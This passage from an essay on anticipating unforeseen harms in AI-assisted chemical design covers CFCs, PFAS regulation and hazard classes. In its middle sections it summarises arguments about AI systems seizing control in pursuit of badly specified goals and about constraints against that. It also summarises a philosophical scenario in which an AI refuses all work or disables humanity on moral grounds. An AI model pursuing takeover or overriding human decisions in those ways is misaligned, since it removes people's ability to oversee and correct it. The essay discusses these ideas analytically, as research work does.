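Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that obviously nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife. He wanted an argument that the risk was large, or that working on it would do a lot of good. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept pulling up the wheels by mistake. The solution was to attach a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever, because even more careful pilots would still have made the mistake occasionally.

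Wentworth also compared this to rolling dice. Designers roll once if they solve a safety problem themselves, but if they leave it to users, every use is another roll. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous oversight, a thousand uses carry about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a hundred thousand uses make at least one almost certain.

Shah accepted this but thought the conclusion too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them, and he saw no reason for this to stop with AI. If the risk falls fast enough, the expected number of disasters stays finite however long people keep taking the risk. For example, a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the first year that shrinks by a tenth every year adds up to 0.1 expected disasters in total.

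Drug testing since thalidomide supports Shah's view. But people learn only from accidents that they notice and survive. They used CFCs for four decades before learning that the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and they might not learn that someone can build a warhead in a garage until one destroys a city. Even an expected 0.1 disasters of that size would be very bad.

Another commenter read the story as one about misuse, since GPT-N did what the user wanted and other people built the bombs. On this view, the remedy is to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to limit what the public version can do. Responding to a similar proposal in a separate exchange, Wentworth agreed that developers must restrict access to an AI that could hand out plans for warheads, but said that a small group with excellent intentions could still ask for a generator, forget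 about bombs, and publish the design. The bomb-makers did misuse the generator, but how easily it converts into a weapon is a property of the design, and a reviewer could have checked that before release.

Other commenters doubted the details, noting that fusion takes a huge amount of electricity to start and that the authorities already watch for unusual power use. Getting a design is rarely the only obstacle to building something dangerous, and in this case the other obstacles might be enough to prevent it. Those obstacles would do little to stop someone from building a weapon out of ordinary materials.

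One reply raised a worry about models that imitate human writing. Suppose 99 per cent of the people who could invent such a reactor would see the danger and keep quiet. The only article on how to build one would then come from someone who had missed the danger, and a model that predicted the text of such an article would repeat the oversight.

### Harms nobody asked about and harms nobody knows

Anyone could have learned of the danger by asking GPT-N, but no one in 1930 could have told General Motors about the harm to ozone. A designer can deal with the first kind of failure by taking a minute to ask what could go wrong that the list does not mention.

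It would be better if AI systems raised such dangers unprompted. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes SAGE-Eval, a benchmark that measures whether they do. The benchmark draws on 104 safety facts from health, safety and regulatory authorities. In one prompt, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old child, who could choke on them. The model should mention the hazard, because a bare refusal would not tell the parent about it. A companion set of harmless prompts identifies models that have merely learned to refuse. SAGE-Eval scores models by fact, so a model that warns about tomatoes in only a few phrasings of the request gets little credit.

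*Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025) covers harmless requests that a model fulfils in a harmful way. An agent asked to free up disk space might give sound advice and then recommend deleting files that the user can never recover. The paper includes a benchmark of 650 such pairs of instructions and risks and reports the problem in many different models.

These benchmarks use everyday dangers that an expert would recognise at once. Nobody appears to have published one that gives a model a new design and its safety list, then scores the model on the serious harms it names that are not on the list. Such a test would also have to count false alarms, because a model can easily produce a hundred worries about any refrigerant, and a reviewer who gets that many for every candidate will soon stop reading them.

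Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* that an AI design system may overlook requirements that seem obvious to people but are hard to put into words. They add that a company that replaces its engineers with such a system also loses the people who might have objected.

Some harms are not yet known but could be inferred largely from published evidence. In 1973 nobody knew that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but most of the evidence was already in print when Molina and Rowland put it together. A system that reads the whole literature might make such connections sooner than any person. *Computational Tools to Facilitate Early Warning of New Emerging Risk Chemicals* proposes software that scans papers, patents and environmental samples, then scores each chemical's likely exposure and effects, in some cases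 before anyone sells it. According to *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants*, language models can already find warning signs in accident reports, though people still have to check the results by hand.

When the evidence does not exist yet, someone has to do new science, and AI models can now do part of it. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model good at this by varying the share of "monofacts", facts that appear only once, in training data on materials science and on how genes switch on and off. Models trained on a larger share of monofacts made more discoveries.

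If most of the species in a birdwatcher's notebook appear only once, there are probably many more still to see, whereas a notebook full of repeats suggests that the list is nearly complete. Similarly, a model trained on data in which most facts appear only once assigns some probability to facts absent from its training data, and some of those turn out to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the relationship weakened when a model's probabilities were badly calibrated.

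A new harm pathway may be harder to find than another fact of a familiar type, and confirming it can require measurements. Even if an AI had been the first to propose the reactions on polar clouds, someone would still have had to fly an aircraft into the Antarctic vortex to confirm them.

### Could a model have foreseen the ozone loss?

A direct test is now possible in principle. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released a language model trained only on text from before 1931. Midgley announced CFC-12 in April 1930, so a researcher could describe the gas to talkie, explain that factories would one day make a million tons of such compounds a year, and ask what might go wrong. No one appears to have published this experiment. The Decoder reports that the project's larger question is whether such a model can anticipate discoveries made after its cutoff.

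If talkie failed, its size might be the reason. It has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its developers planned a much larger version for the summer of 2026. A more informative experiment would use several training cutoffs, such as 1930, 1960 and the middle of 1973, to find out when the prediction became possible. It should include a harmless unreactive gas such as argon as a control, because equally strong warnings about both gases would not show that a model had predicted the harm.

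The nearest existing work is in astronomy. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes systems that generate research questions from the literature up to a chosen date, so that researchers can check the questions against later papers. If those later papers were in a model's training data, they could inflate its score. One system used GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024. Later work answered 14.7 per cent of its questions from before that date and 16.0 per cent of those from after it. This difference is well within chance, so prior exposure to the papers probably did not inflate the score.

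The questions were broad, scoring about 1.1 out of 3 for specificity. Later papers touched on more than 90 per cent of them but settled few. This breadth may matter less for safety than for astronomy. Rowland, for example, started from the very broad question of where the molecules would end up.

### Two AI-designed coolants

In May 2025, Microsoft's *Transforming R&D with agentic AI* announced a new liquid for immersion cooling, in which computers sit in a bath of coolant. Many existing coolants contain PFAS, which regulators increasingly restrict. VentureBeat reports that the researchers screened hundreds of thousands of alternatives. The search took about 200 hours, and chemists had made the selected substance within four months. Some of its main properties matched the predictions. In April 2026, Microsoft still described it as a prototype.

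Refgen's candidates make a useful comparison, though nobody has made any of those:

| Property | Microsoft's coolant | Refgen's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PFAS | Excluded, under three definitions | Screened out only after generation |
| Cooling performance | Some main properties measured | Predicted, with a minimum |
| Flammability | Not mentioned | Predicted, with a limit |
| Warming potential | Not mentioned | Predicted, below 10 |
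| Toxicity | No data given | One chemical group excluded, no predictor |
| Persistence | No data given | Only as part of warming potential |
| Breakdown products | No data given | No constraint |
| Ozone depletion | Not mentioned | No constraint |

Microsoft may have checked far more than it published in its announcement. Its exclusion of PFAS covers thousands of related chemicals and whatever harms they share. But the label "non-PFAS" does not show how the coolant affects fish or what it turns into in a river. For a substance in a sealed tank, the tank would more likely limit harm reliably than a list of exclusions would, if the operators control leaks and disposal.

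Refgen's limit on warming potential is a poor check on persistence, because a gas that absorbs very little infrared light could last for centuries and still score below 10.

One of the two example molecules from Goldszal and colleagues shows how a list of constraints can miss a known danger. It is a short chain of one carbon and two nitrogen atoms, with four fluorine atoms, three of them on the nitrogens. Its predicted coefficient of performance is 6.7, its critical temperature 338 kelvin, its warming potential about 4 and its lower flammability limit 0.52 kilograms per cubic metre, so it meets every condition on the list. Compounds with bonds between nitrogen and fluorine are often powerful oxidisers, and some organic ones are explosive. The list excluded fluorine attached to oxygen but not to nitrogen.

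Asking about the structure would probably fix this kind of failure. A chemist would object to it immediately, and a good language model might well do the same. Goldszal and colleagues say they still need to add stability to their criteria and work with chemists in a laboratory, so nobody was about to use the compound in a refrigerator.

### Adding constraints until harm stops paying

*Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, is the most direct defence of long lists of constraints. It is about AI systems that might take over the world in pursuit of a badly worded goal. In the familiar debate about such systems, people usually conclude that constraints are hopeless, because each time one person adds a constraint to close a catastrophic loophole in a proposed goal, another person finds another loophole.

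That conclusion depends on what titotal calls the unbeatability hypothesis, the idea that the chance of a takeover never falls below some high level however many constraints people add. If instead each constraint makes the next loophole harder to use, the chance might fall from 99 per cent to 90, then 80, and so on, and adding constraints would be like debugging a program. No AI is omnipotent, so enough constraints would eventually make a takeover too hard for it. Long before that, the drawbacks of a takeover may outweigh its benefits to the system, making the ordinary way of doing the job more attractive.

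The essay proposes three constraints in particular. A bounded goal gives no reward beyond a set amount, so a machine told to make one paperclip gains nothing by conquering the planet. A time limit prevents the system from hiding for twenty years while it grows more powerful. A death counter removes all further reward once the system has caused a human death, and saving other people cannot reset it. The combined instruction is to make at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without killing anyone or shortening any group's lives by more than ten years.

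One commenter replied that constraints tend to fail together because the same people think of them. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of breaching a wall of red bricks, adding a wall of blue bricks would cut the chance to 25 per cent only if the two walls failed independently, and whatever breaks red bricks will probably break blue ones. titotal answered that some constraints do change the task, since nobody could conquer medieval France in one second.

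Both points are sound, and they apply to different lists. A time limit or a cap on quantity works even if nobody has imagined the particular attack. But twenty more tests for fire, poison and corrosion would not have revealed that CFC-12 damages the ozone layer. The problem could get worse if many companies relied on one AI model to write their lists, because the lists would all miss the same harms. Göpfert and colleagues make a similar point about biases in AI design systems, which would be global, unlike the local biases of a single department.

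Another commenter, Mauricio, objected that tight constraints make a system less useful, especially for long-term or large-scale planning. titotal thought that even loose constraints would help a great deal. The owner would lose nothing from a cap of a trillion paperclips, since more would flood the market, and the cap would reduce what the machine could gain from a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude.

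titotal's argument relies on deterrence, which makes it hard to apply to chemicals. It applies to a system that considers a harmful plan and decides the plan is not worth the trouble. Nobody planned to thin the ozone layer or gained from thinning it, so a heavier penalty would have changed nothing. titotal concedes that harming many people by accident is far easier than killing everyone, and that these techniques might not prevent such accidents.

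The three constraints would have done different amounts of good in the search for a refrigerant. A one-year limit would have ended the design work, but the gas would still have stayed in the air for a century. The death counter depends on a forecast, and the best forecast in 1930 was that CFC-12 would save lives. A cap on total production, which is a bounded goal, would have limited the damage without a forecast.

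### A clause that forbids all harm

A designer could try to close every gap at once by adding the words "cause no harm". On paper, this covers every pathway. In practice, someone has to decide whether a given design complies, and the only way to do so is to estimate its harm. With h(x) for the true harm of design x and ĥ(x) for the estimate, the clause "h(x) = 0" becomes the test

ĥ(x) ≤ c

where c is the smallest harm that the estimate can reliably detect. A pathway that nobody has thought of adds nothing to ĥ(x), so CFC-12 would have passed. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that aims for mathematical proofs of safety, has a related difficulty, because each proof is relative to a model of the world.

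The clause is more useful against harms that the AI could have named. It would give GPT-N a reason to consider bombs before handing over the plans. A commenter on Wentworth's scenario suggested a version in which the system keeps talking to the user until it is clear that the user understands and accepts the consequences.

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) examines a general version of the idea. He imagines an AI that follows some set of moral rules and also a set of absolute prohibitions, such as never killing people, which may seem to make it safe by definition. Almost every action has some small chance of causing serious harm, so if the AI must avoid any such chance, it can do nothing.

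The natural repair is to let the AI act when the probability of a safe outcome is above a threshold. Any particular threshold is arbitrary, and some are plainly too loose. titotal's death counter would count an action when the probability of a death exceeds, say, 90 per cent. On its own, that rule would allow an action with an 80 per cent chance of killing someone, though the essay adds a running check on the total. A threshold also gives no guidance when every option is forbidden. In D'Alessandro's example, the AI must choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction, and it matters enormously that it can tell which is worse.

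A risk threshold for each design also doesn't bound the total risk unless there is a limit on how many designs people build. If a rule allows any design with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and people build a million designs that each come close to that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, assuming the risks are independent.

Many philosophers prefer a softer rule, in which harms count for much more than benefits but not infinitely more. D'Alessandro argues that this rule can go wrong too, citing what Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill call the paralysis argument. Almost anything a person does, even driving to the shops, slightly changes when other people conceive children, and so which children are born. Those children and their descendants will suffer and cause harms. They will also enjoy and bring about many benefits, but probably not enough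 to outweigh harms that count for so much more. If causing harm is also much worse than allowing it, the best course is to do as little as possible.

An AI that reasoned like this might refuse to work. In D'Alessandro's more alarming scenario, it expects people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, judges this to be a terrible wrong, and disables humanity before that can happen. He claims only that some respectable moral theories allow such conclusions. He also thinks there is a good reply to the paralysis argument, which is that the special objection to causing harm does not apply to behaviour that leaves nobody at greater risk than before.

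A design tool would face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a new refrigerant will save 100 lives, but an honest forecast puts the chance of a hidden harm that would kill 10,000 people at 1 per cent. The expected loss is also 100 lives, so if the rule counts harms ten times as much as benefits, it forbids the refrigerant. That would have been the right decision for CFC-12. But when nobody knows of a specific danger, the forecast is much the same for every new gas, so the rule would also have forbidden the harmless ones and kept methyl chloride in home refrigerators.

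## Hazard classes and the regulation of whole families of substances

Chemical regulators can partly address harms that nobody can forecast. They pick a property that makes damage larger or harder to undo, such as a very long life in the environment, and apply one rule to every substance that has it. A *hazard class* is a group of substances that regulators treat together because they share a property or a chemical structure.

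### Judging one substance at a time

Most chemical regulation deals with one substance at a time. A regulator gathers evidence on a chemical, decides whether it does unacceptable harm, and restricts it by name. This avoids removing useful products just because a related chemical is poisonous, but it is slow. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. Restricting a single one takes the EU five years on average. At that rate, restricting 1,400 one after another would take 7,000 years, and running fifty procedures at once would still take 140 years.

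The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lived organic pollutants, sets criteria for a whole class of chemicals, but governments add chemicals to it individually. The criteria cover persistence, accumulation in living things, toxicity and long-distance travel. Governments listed PFOS, once used in stain repellents and firefighting foam, in 2009. They added its relative PFOA, which manufacturers used to make Teflon, in 2019, and another relative, PFHxS, in 2022.

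Bowles (2022) points out in *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms* that nearly all the chemicals on that list contain chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Few organisms have enzymes that can break such molecules down. A chemist could therefore have guessed from structure alone which chemical families many of the later entries would come from.

Classes defined by structure are easier to apply than classes defined by measured properties. Anyone can tell from a formula whether a molecule is a PFAS, even if no one has made it yet, so a design program can check a million candidates in an afternoon. Deciding whether a substance is persistent usually requires measuring or estimating how fast it breaks down, so regulators still have to examine the members of a persistence class one by one. According to the consultancy Freyr Solutions, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee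 gave its first opinion under one of the EU's new classes for very persistent substances in December 2025, and that opinion covered one chemical.

### The European criteria

EU law defines four hazard classes by combining persistence with other properties. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has long included two of them, *persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic* (PBT) and *very persistent and very bioaccumulative* (vPvB). In 2023 the EU added both to its labelling law, along with two new classes, *persistent, mobile and toxic* (PMT) and *very persistent and very mobile* (vPvM).

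The thresholds are numerical. A substance meets the criterion if its half-life, the time in which half of it breaks down, exceeds the limit in any one of the five settings.

| Measurement | Ordinary threshold | "Very" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuary water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 180 days | over 180 days |
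| Half-life in fresh or estuary sediment | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Bioaccumulation: concentration in a fish or other water animal divided by concentration in the water | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
| Mobility: logarithm of how strongly soil carbon holds the substance | below 3 | below 2 |

A substance counts as toxic if long-term exposure to concentrations of 0.01 milligrams per litre or less harms aquatic life, or if regulators have classified it as likely to cause cancer, mutations, reproductive harm or organ damage from repeated exposure.

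Neither of the "very" classes requires evidence of toxicity. If a substance stays in the environment for years and builds up in animals, a laboratory cannot easily reproduce a lifetime of exposure to it, and nobody can remove it if it proves harmful. Legislators treated this combination of persistence and accumulation as sufficient reason for concern.

The mobility classes address exposure through water, a gap in the older criteria that PFAS exposed. Those criteria focus on food because the notorious pollutants of the twentieth century built up in fat and passed along food chains. A chemical that dissolves easily and moves easily through soil reaches people through groundwater instead. Bowles compares PFAS with a group of brominated flame retardants that also meet the PBT criteria. The flame retardants barely dissolve in water, while the best-known PFAS dissolve at concentrations thousands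 of times higher and have reached large numbers of people in Sweden and the United States through drinking water.

CFC-12 would not have met the criteria for either of the older hazard classes, PBT and vPvB. Both require a substance to accumulate in living things as well as persist, and CFC-12 hardly builds up in fish, although it would almost certainly count as very persistent. The EU has a separate class for substances that harm the ozone layer, but legislators created it only after the damage had been done.

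### Why persistence alone might be enough

Ian Cousins, an environmental chemist at Stockholm University, and colleagues proposed in 2019 that regulators should be able to restrict a chemical solely because it is highly persistent. If people keep releasing a chemical that barely breaks down, its concentration keeps rising, whatever its other properties. This makes effects more likely to appear, including ones nobody has thought of. Once someone identifies an effect, the contamination may take decades or centuries to clear. *The Unintentional Role of Chemical Regulation in Regrettable Substitution*, by Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, cites this reasoning as a basis for managing PFAS, which are called "forever chemicals" because most of them are so persistent.

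A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let E be the mass released each year, B the burden (the mass present in the environment), and τ the average time a molecule survives. Each year, a fraction 1/τ of the burden breaks down, so

dB/dt = E − B/τ

The burden stops growing when breakdown matches emissions, at B = Eτ. Let G = Eτ − B be the distance still to go. Then dG/dt = −G/τ, so G shrinks exponentially. If nothing was present at the start, G begins at Eτ, and

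B(t) = Eτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Suppose factories release 1 million tonnes a year for 50 years and then stop.

| Mass present | τ = 1 year | τ = 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 years of emissions | 1 million tonnes | 39 million tonnes |
| 10 years after emissions stop | about 45 tonnes | 36 million tonnes |
| 50 years after emissions stop | practically none | 24 million tonnes |
| Ceiling if emissions never stopped | 1 million tonnes | 100 million tonnes |

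In the early decades, the long-lived substance accumulates almost as fast as factories make it, and the amount present is still far below its maximum when someone notices the harm. The short-lived substance levels off within a few years, so any effect that depends on the amount present should show up early. That amount also falls soon after a ban.

The formula gives the burden in tonnes, but damage also depends on the substance's potency. If yearly harm is proportional to the burden, a tonne that lasts a century does a hundred times as much total damage as an equally potent tonne that lasts a year. But potency varies. The quinone from tyres kills coho salmon at concentrations that many long-lived chemicals could exceed without visible effect. The argument from persistence is strongest where people know little about potency, because then they have no reason to expect the long-lived substance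 to be less potent.

The EU thresholds are also far below the lifetimes that make this argument strong. A half-life of 180 days in soil means an average lifetime of about 260 days, so at steady emissions the amount in the soil never reaches one year's emissions. CFC-12 has an average lifetime about 140 times as long. A regulator who wanted to act on persistence alone would have to set the threshold much higher than the current one for "very persistent", or restrict many chemicals that never accumulate much.

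Instead of banning a substance, regulators could use the formula to cap its emissions. Since the burden never exceeds Eτ, capping emissions at a chosen limit divided by τ would keep the burden below that limit. For a substance with a 100-year lifetime and a limit of 1 million tonnes, the cap would be 10,000 tonnes a year. Regulators would still have to choose the limit without knowing the harm.

### From PFOA to its replacements

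*Regrettable substitution* means replacing a restricted substance with a similar one that proves harmful too. PFAS are the standard example.

In 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS by the end of 2002. The US Environmental Protection Agency and eight companies then agreed a voluntary programme to phase out PFOA by the end of 2015. PFOS and PFOA have chains of eight carbon atoms, and most of the replacements had shorter chains or, like the chemical sold as GenX, an oxygen atom in the chain. Dosunmu and colleagues report that many of these replacements are about as persistent and mobile as the originals. They build up less in the body and are less toxic, but manufacturers often need to use more of a shorter-chain replacement to get the same result, because an eight-carbon chain gives the best surface activity.

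Regulators are now also concerned about GenX, PFHxS and a four-carbon compound called PFBS. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* acknowledges that restricting individual PFAS often leads to replacements that are also hazardous, and the European Court of Auditors reached the same conclusion.

Dosunmu and colleagues argue that regulation unintentionally contributed to this. A company that sells coatings that repel oil and water already has the factory, suppliers and chemists for fluorinated chains. When a rule bans one named compound, the cheapest legal response is usually to change the molecule as little as the rule requires. As in the search for a refrigerant, the best-performing substitutes are close to the banned substance and likely to share the trait that made it dangerous.

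Restriction criteria can influence which compounds chemists choose, just as lists of named substances can. A compound with a shorter carbon chain accumulates less in organisms, so it is less likely to be classed as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), but it also tends to be more mobile. The EU had no hazard class for mobility until 2023.

This account rests mainly on the history of one family of chemicals. Nobody can observe what companies would have made if regulators had restricted all PFAS in 2006, when the EU first restricted PFOS. Manufacturers also withheld evidence of harm for decades, so the rules were not the only cause. Still, the mechanism requires only ordinary commercial motives, and a similar sequence occurred with refrigerants.

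### From CFCs to trifluoroacetic acid

After the Montreal Protocol, refrigerant makers moved first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, but they still contain some chlorine. The most common, R-22, does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFC-11. Makers then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, and later to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which cause almost no direct warming.

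Some HFCs and HFOs break down partly or wholly into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which dissolves in water and moves easily through soil. No known natural process breaks TFA down at a significant rate. The table gives one gas from each family, with lifetimes and warming potentials from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 assessment. The last column is based on the structural definition of PFAS in the EU's current proposal.

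| Refrigerant | Average lifetime | Warming potential | Share that becomes TFA | PFAS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | about 100 years | 10,200 | none | no |
| R-22 (HCFC) | 12 years | 1,760 | none | no |
| R-134a (HFC) | 13 years | 1,300 | roughly 7 to 20 per cent | yes |
| R-1234yf (HFO) | 11 days | below 1 | nearly all | yes |

R-1234yf and TFA have almost the same molecular weight, so a tonne of the gas becomes about a tonne of the acid. The relevant τ in the burden formula is therefore the lifetime of the acid, not the 11 days that the gas lasts. A persistence test that covers only the original molecule will make the HFO look like the best gas in the table.

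How much TFA matters is still in dispute. Scientists who advise the Montreal Protocol have judged that the amounts expected this century pose little risk. Germany proposed in 2025 that the EU classify it as toxic to reproduction, very persistent and very mobile. If the advisers are right, HFOs will have been a good replacement. Even if they are wrong, each substitution reduced a serious harm, and few people would want to go back to CFC-12. The substitutions were "regrettable" in the sense that chemists solved the listed problem but kept a trait, the strong bond between carbon and fluorine, that caused the next problem.

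Some campaigners think the last step was avoidable. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on ‘forever chemicals’* describes fluorinated gases as part of the PFAS problem as well as a climate threat. The agency also complains that the EU's rules on these gases, which it considers the most ambitious in the world, still permit an unnecessary move to PFAS refrigerants in many cases. It favours non-fluorinated fluids such as the "natural" refrigerants, which include propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide. Two of these were in use before Midgley started work, and engineers would again have to manage the fire and poisoning risks he was trying to remove, though with better equipment.

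### The EU's universal PFAS restriction

The EU is now trying to regulate the whole PFAS family at once. In January 2023, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway submitted a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that covers the manufacture, sale and use of all PFAS except some that break down fully. *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (De la Flor Tejero, 2026) reports that a first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. The five countries revised the text in June 2025 and added eight sectors, including printing, seals, military equipment and explosives, to the 14 they had already assessed in detail.

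The proposal counts a molecule as part of the family if it contains at least one carbon atom that carries three fluorine atoms (−CF₃) or two (−CF₂−) and has no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine attached. It excludes a few structures that degrade completely.

ECHA's two scientific committees had to judge three options:

- a full ban after 18 months
- a ban after 18 months with exemptions for particular uses, most of them for a further five or twelve years
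- continued use in some sectors under strict conditions or emission limits

The Committee for Risk Assessment, which considers only hazards and emissions, adopted its opinion in March 2026. According to the law firm Linklaters, the committee preferred a full ban, estimating that it would cut emissions by 96 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a ban with exemptions. The difference is about 700,000 tonnes over 30 years. Those figures imply emissions of roughly 3.5 million tonnes without a restriction, about 140,000 tonnes under a full ban, and 840,000 tonnes with the exemptions. Since most PFAS or their final breakdown products hardly degrade, nearly all of these emissions would still be in the environment at the end of the period.

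The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis, which also weighs costs, supported a ban with exemptions in a draft that same month and thought a full ban would probably be disproportionate. It wanted each exemption to depend on how easily users could switch, how much the use emits, and what the ban or the pollution would cost society. A lack of perfect alternatives would not be enough to justify an exemption, because users can often accept somewhat worse performance if the product still works safely. For the eight sectors added in 2025, which neither committee had assessed in detail, it proposed a temporary exemption for every use.

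The committee also admitted that it lacked the data to confirm that its preferred option was proportionate overall. Regulating a whole family shifts the need for evidence from the toxicity of each chemical to the value of each use. Users of PFAS have a strong motive to supply that evidence, and the consultation on the draft brought 3,511 comments in 60 days. Regulators can therefore expect to hear within weeks from companies that stand to lose a useful chemical, but they will not receive comments about harms that nobody has noticed.

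The economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports that the experts support a ban with specific exceptions. The European Commission must now write the law as an amendment to REACH's list of restrictions. The law is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). A committee of member states will examine it, and the European Parliament and the Council can then veto it. With an 18-month transition, even a law adopted at the start of 2027 would not stop any sales before mid-2028.

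### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors published its report on PFAS the day before the committee's opinion. The auditors found the EU's procedures complex, slow and badly suited to these chemicals, which are numerous, widely used and poorly studied. Under REACH's principle of "no data, no market", companies must supply safety information before they sell a chemical. The auditors concluded that this principle has largely remained theoretical for PFAS, because the law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most of them.

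Formal evaluation of some 10,000 PFAS as one family took a few months longer than the five-year average for a single substance, and the restriction is not yet law. The large proposal also appears to have delayed smaller ones. The auditors note that nobody has started a new EU procedure to restrict any PFAS since 2023, and some countries have introduced stricter national rules in the meantime. If the universal restriction fails or is narrowed in 2027, those years will have produced less protection than smaller restrictions might have.

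Enforcement is weak too. A third of the 27 member states carried out no checks aimed at PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. The auditors want the Commission to speed up the decision on the current proposal by 2027 and to streamline procedures for harmful PFAS in general by 2029. They did not examine the economic effects of a ban, so their criticism of the delay does not show how many exemptions the law should contain.

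### Fluoropolymers, medicines and the edge of the family

Industry's main complaint is that the family includes harmless and valuable substances. Fluoropolymers, such as the solid plastic on a non-stick pan, have molecules too large to pass easily into living cells. CDX, a service for tracking substances in supply chains, describes a study for the European Parliament's industry committee. The study covered six important fluoropolymers as well as fluorinated gases, which manufacturers use in aircraft, defence, green energy and computer chips. It found that substitutes often do not work, and it recommended permanently exempting critical sectors and removing fluorinated gases from the proposal.

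Both ECHA committees rejected a blanket exemption for fluoropolymers. A finished pan coating may be inert, but making it and throwing it away can still cause harm. Factories made Teflon with PFOA for decades, and the Commission's page on PFAS explains that products release these chemicals when they become waste. Only very hot incineration in specialised plants can destroy them. Regulating the whole family covers manufacture and disposal automatically, while judging only the finished plastic misses them. This answers the claim that fluoropolymers are harmless, but only exemptions can address the claim that some uses have no substitute.

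Medicines are harder to regulate as part of the class. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) contains a −CF₃ group, so it meets the definition, as do many other common drugs. Nobody proposes to ban fluoxetine for that reason. The five countries wanted to exclude the active ingredients of medicines, pesticides and biocides, since other laws already govern them. The economic committee's draft did not accept that exclusion as it stood, and the Commission will have to decide what to do instead. The volumes used in medicines are small compared with industrial uses, so the burden formula gives little reason to be strict, and losing a medicine could seriously harm patients.

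Authorities also disagree about which substances belong to the PFAS family, which is why Microsoft tested its coolant against three definitions. In its 2023 rule on reporting PFAS, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a narrower structural definition than the EU proposal does, and under it neither R-1234yf nor TFA is a PFAS. A molecule's effect on a river doesn't depend on how regulators classify it, so at least one of these definitions is wrong for at least one purpose.

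Some arbitrariness at the boundary of a hazard class is tolerable, since a half-life of 61 days is not much worse than one of 59. It becomes a serious problem when designers search right up to the boundary. CFC-12, for example, has two fluorine atoms and two chlorine atoms on its only carbon, and the chlorine takes it outside the definition of PFAS. An optimiser constrained only to avoid PFAS, and rewarded for low flammability, could score well by adding chlorine to fluorinated carbons, and some of the resulting molecules would damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol restricts many such compounds, but it lists them by name, so a specification for a new refrigerant would need its own condition on chlorine.

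### Blind spots inherited from past harms

Bowles raises the deeper objection that regulators build hazard classes, like test lists, from the disasters they already know. Accumulation became a criterion because of pesticides such as DDT, and concern about mobility grew with PFAS. He expects that a chemical will eventually cause serious damage through a property that no class covers.

The history of PFAS supports this, because the PBT criteria existed for years before anyone recognised that PFOS met them. The criteria covered accumulation in animals, but chemists commonly estimated it by measuring how a chemical divided between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. DDT goes almost entirely into the octanol. PFOS accumulates by attaching to proteins, which the octanol test does not measure. Nobody expected a chemical that behaves like a detergent to concentrate up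 the food chain.

Better instruments eventually exposed the mistake. Investigators had found unidentified fluorine compounds in the blood of 3M workers in the mid-1970s, but chemists could not measure PFOS accurately at such low levels until a new technique was developed in the 1990s. They soon found PFOS in stranded sea mammals and in human blood.

Bowles would keep the classes, which are necessary for setting priorities. He also proposes monitoring the environment for subtle changes that the existing classes give no reason to expect, and sharing the results between agencies. Few programmes do this. The Netherlands has a system for identifying new risks from chemicals, and New South Wales in Australia was developing one in 2022. Monitoring cannot prevent the first damage, but it shortens the time people take to notice it. For CFC-12, that was the longest delay that people could have reduced.

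Classes that describe more of a harm pathway miss more harms. "Binds to fat and poisons birds" describes a complete pathway, so it misses any substance that causes harm by another route. "Lasts for a century" describes only a feature that many pathways share. Regulators could have used it to single out CFC-12 without knowing any chlorine chemistry, and PFOS without knowing anything about proteins. Like any rule about persistence, it would also catch argon, which is harmless, and miss diclofenac.

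### Defining a class by purpose

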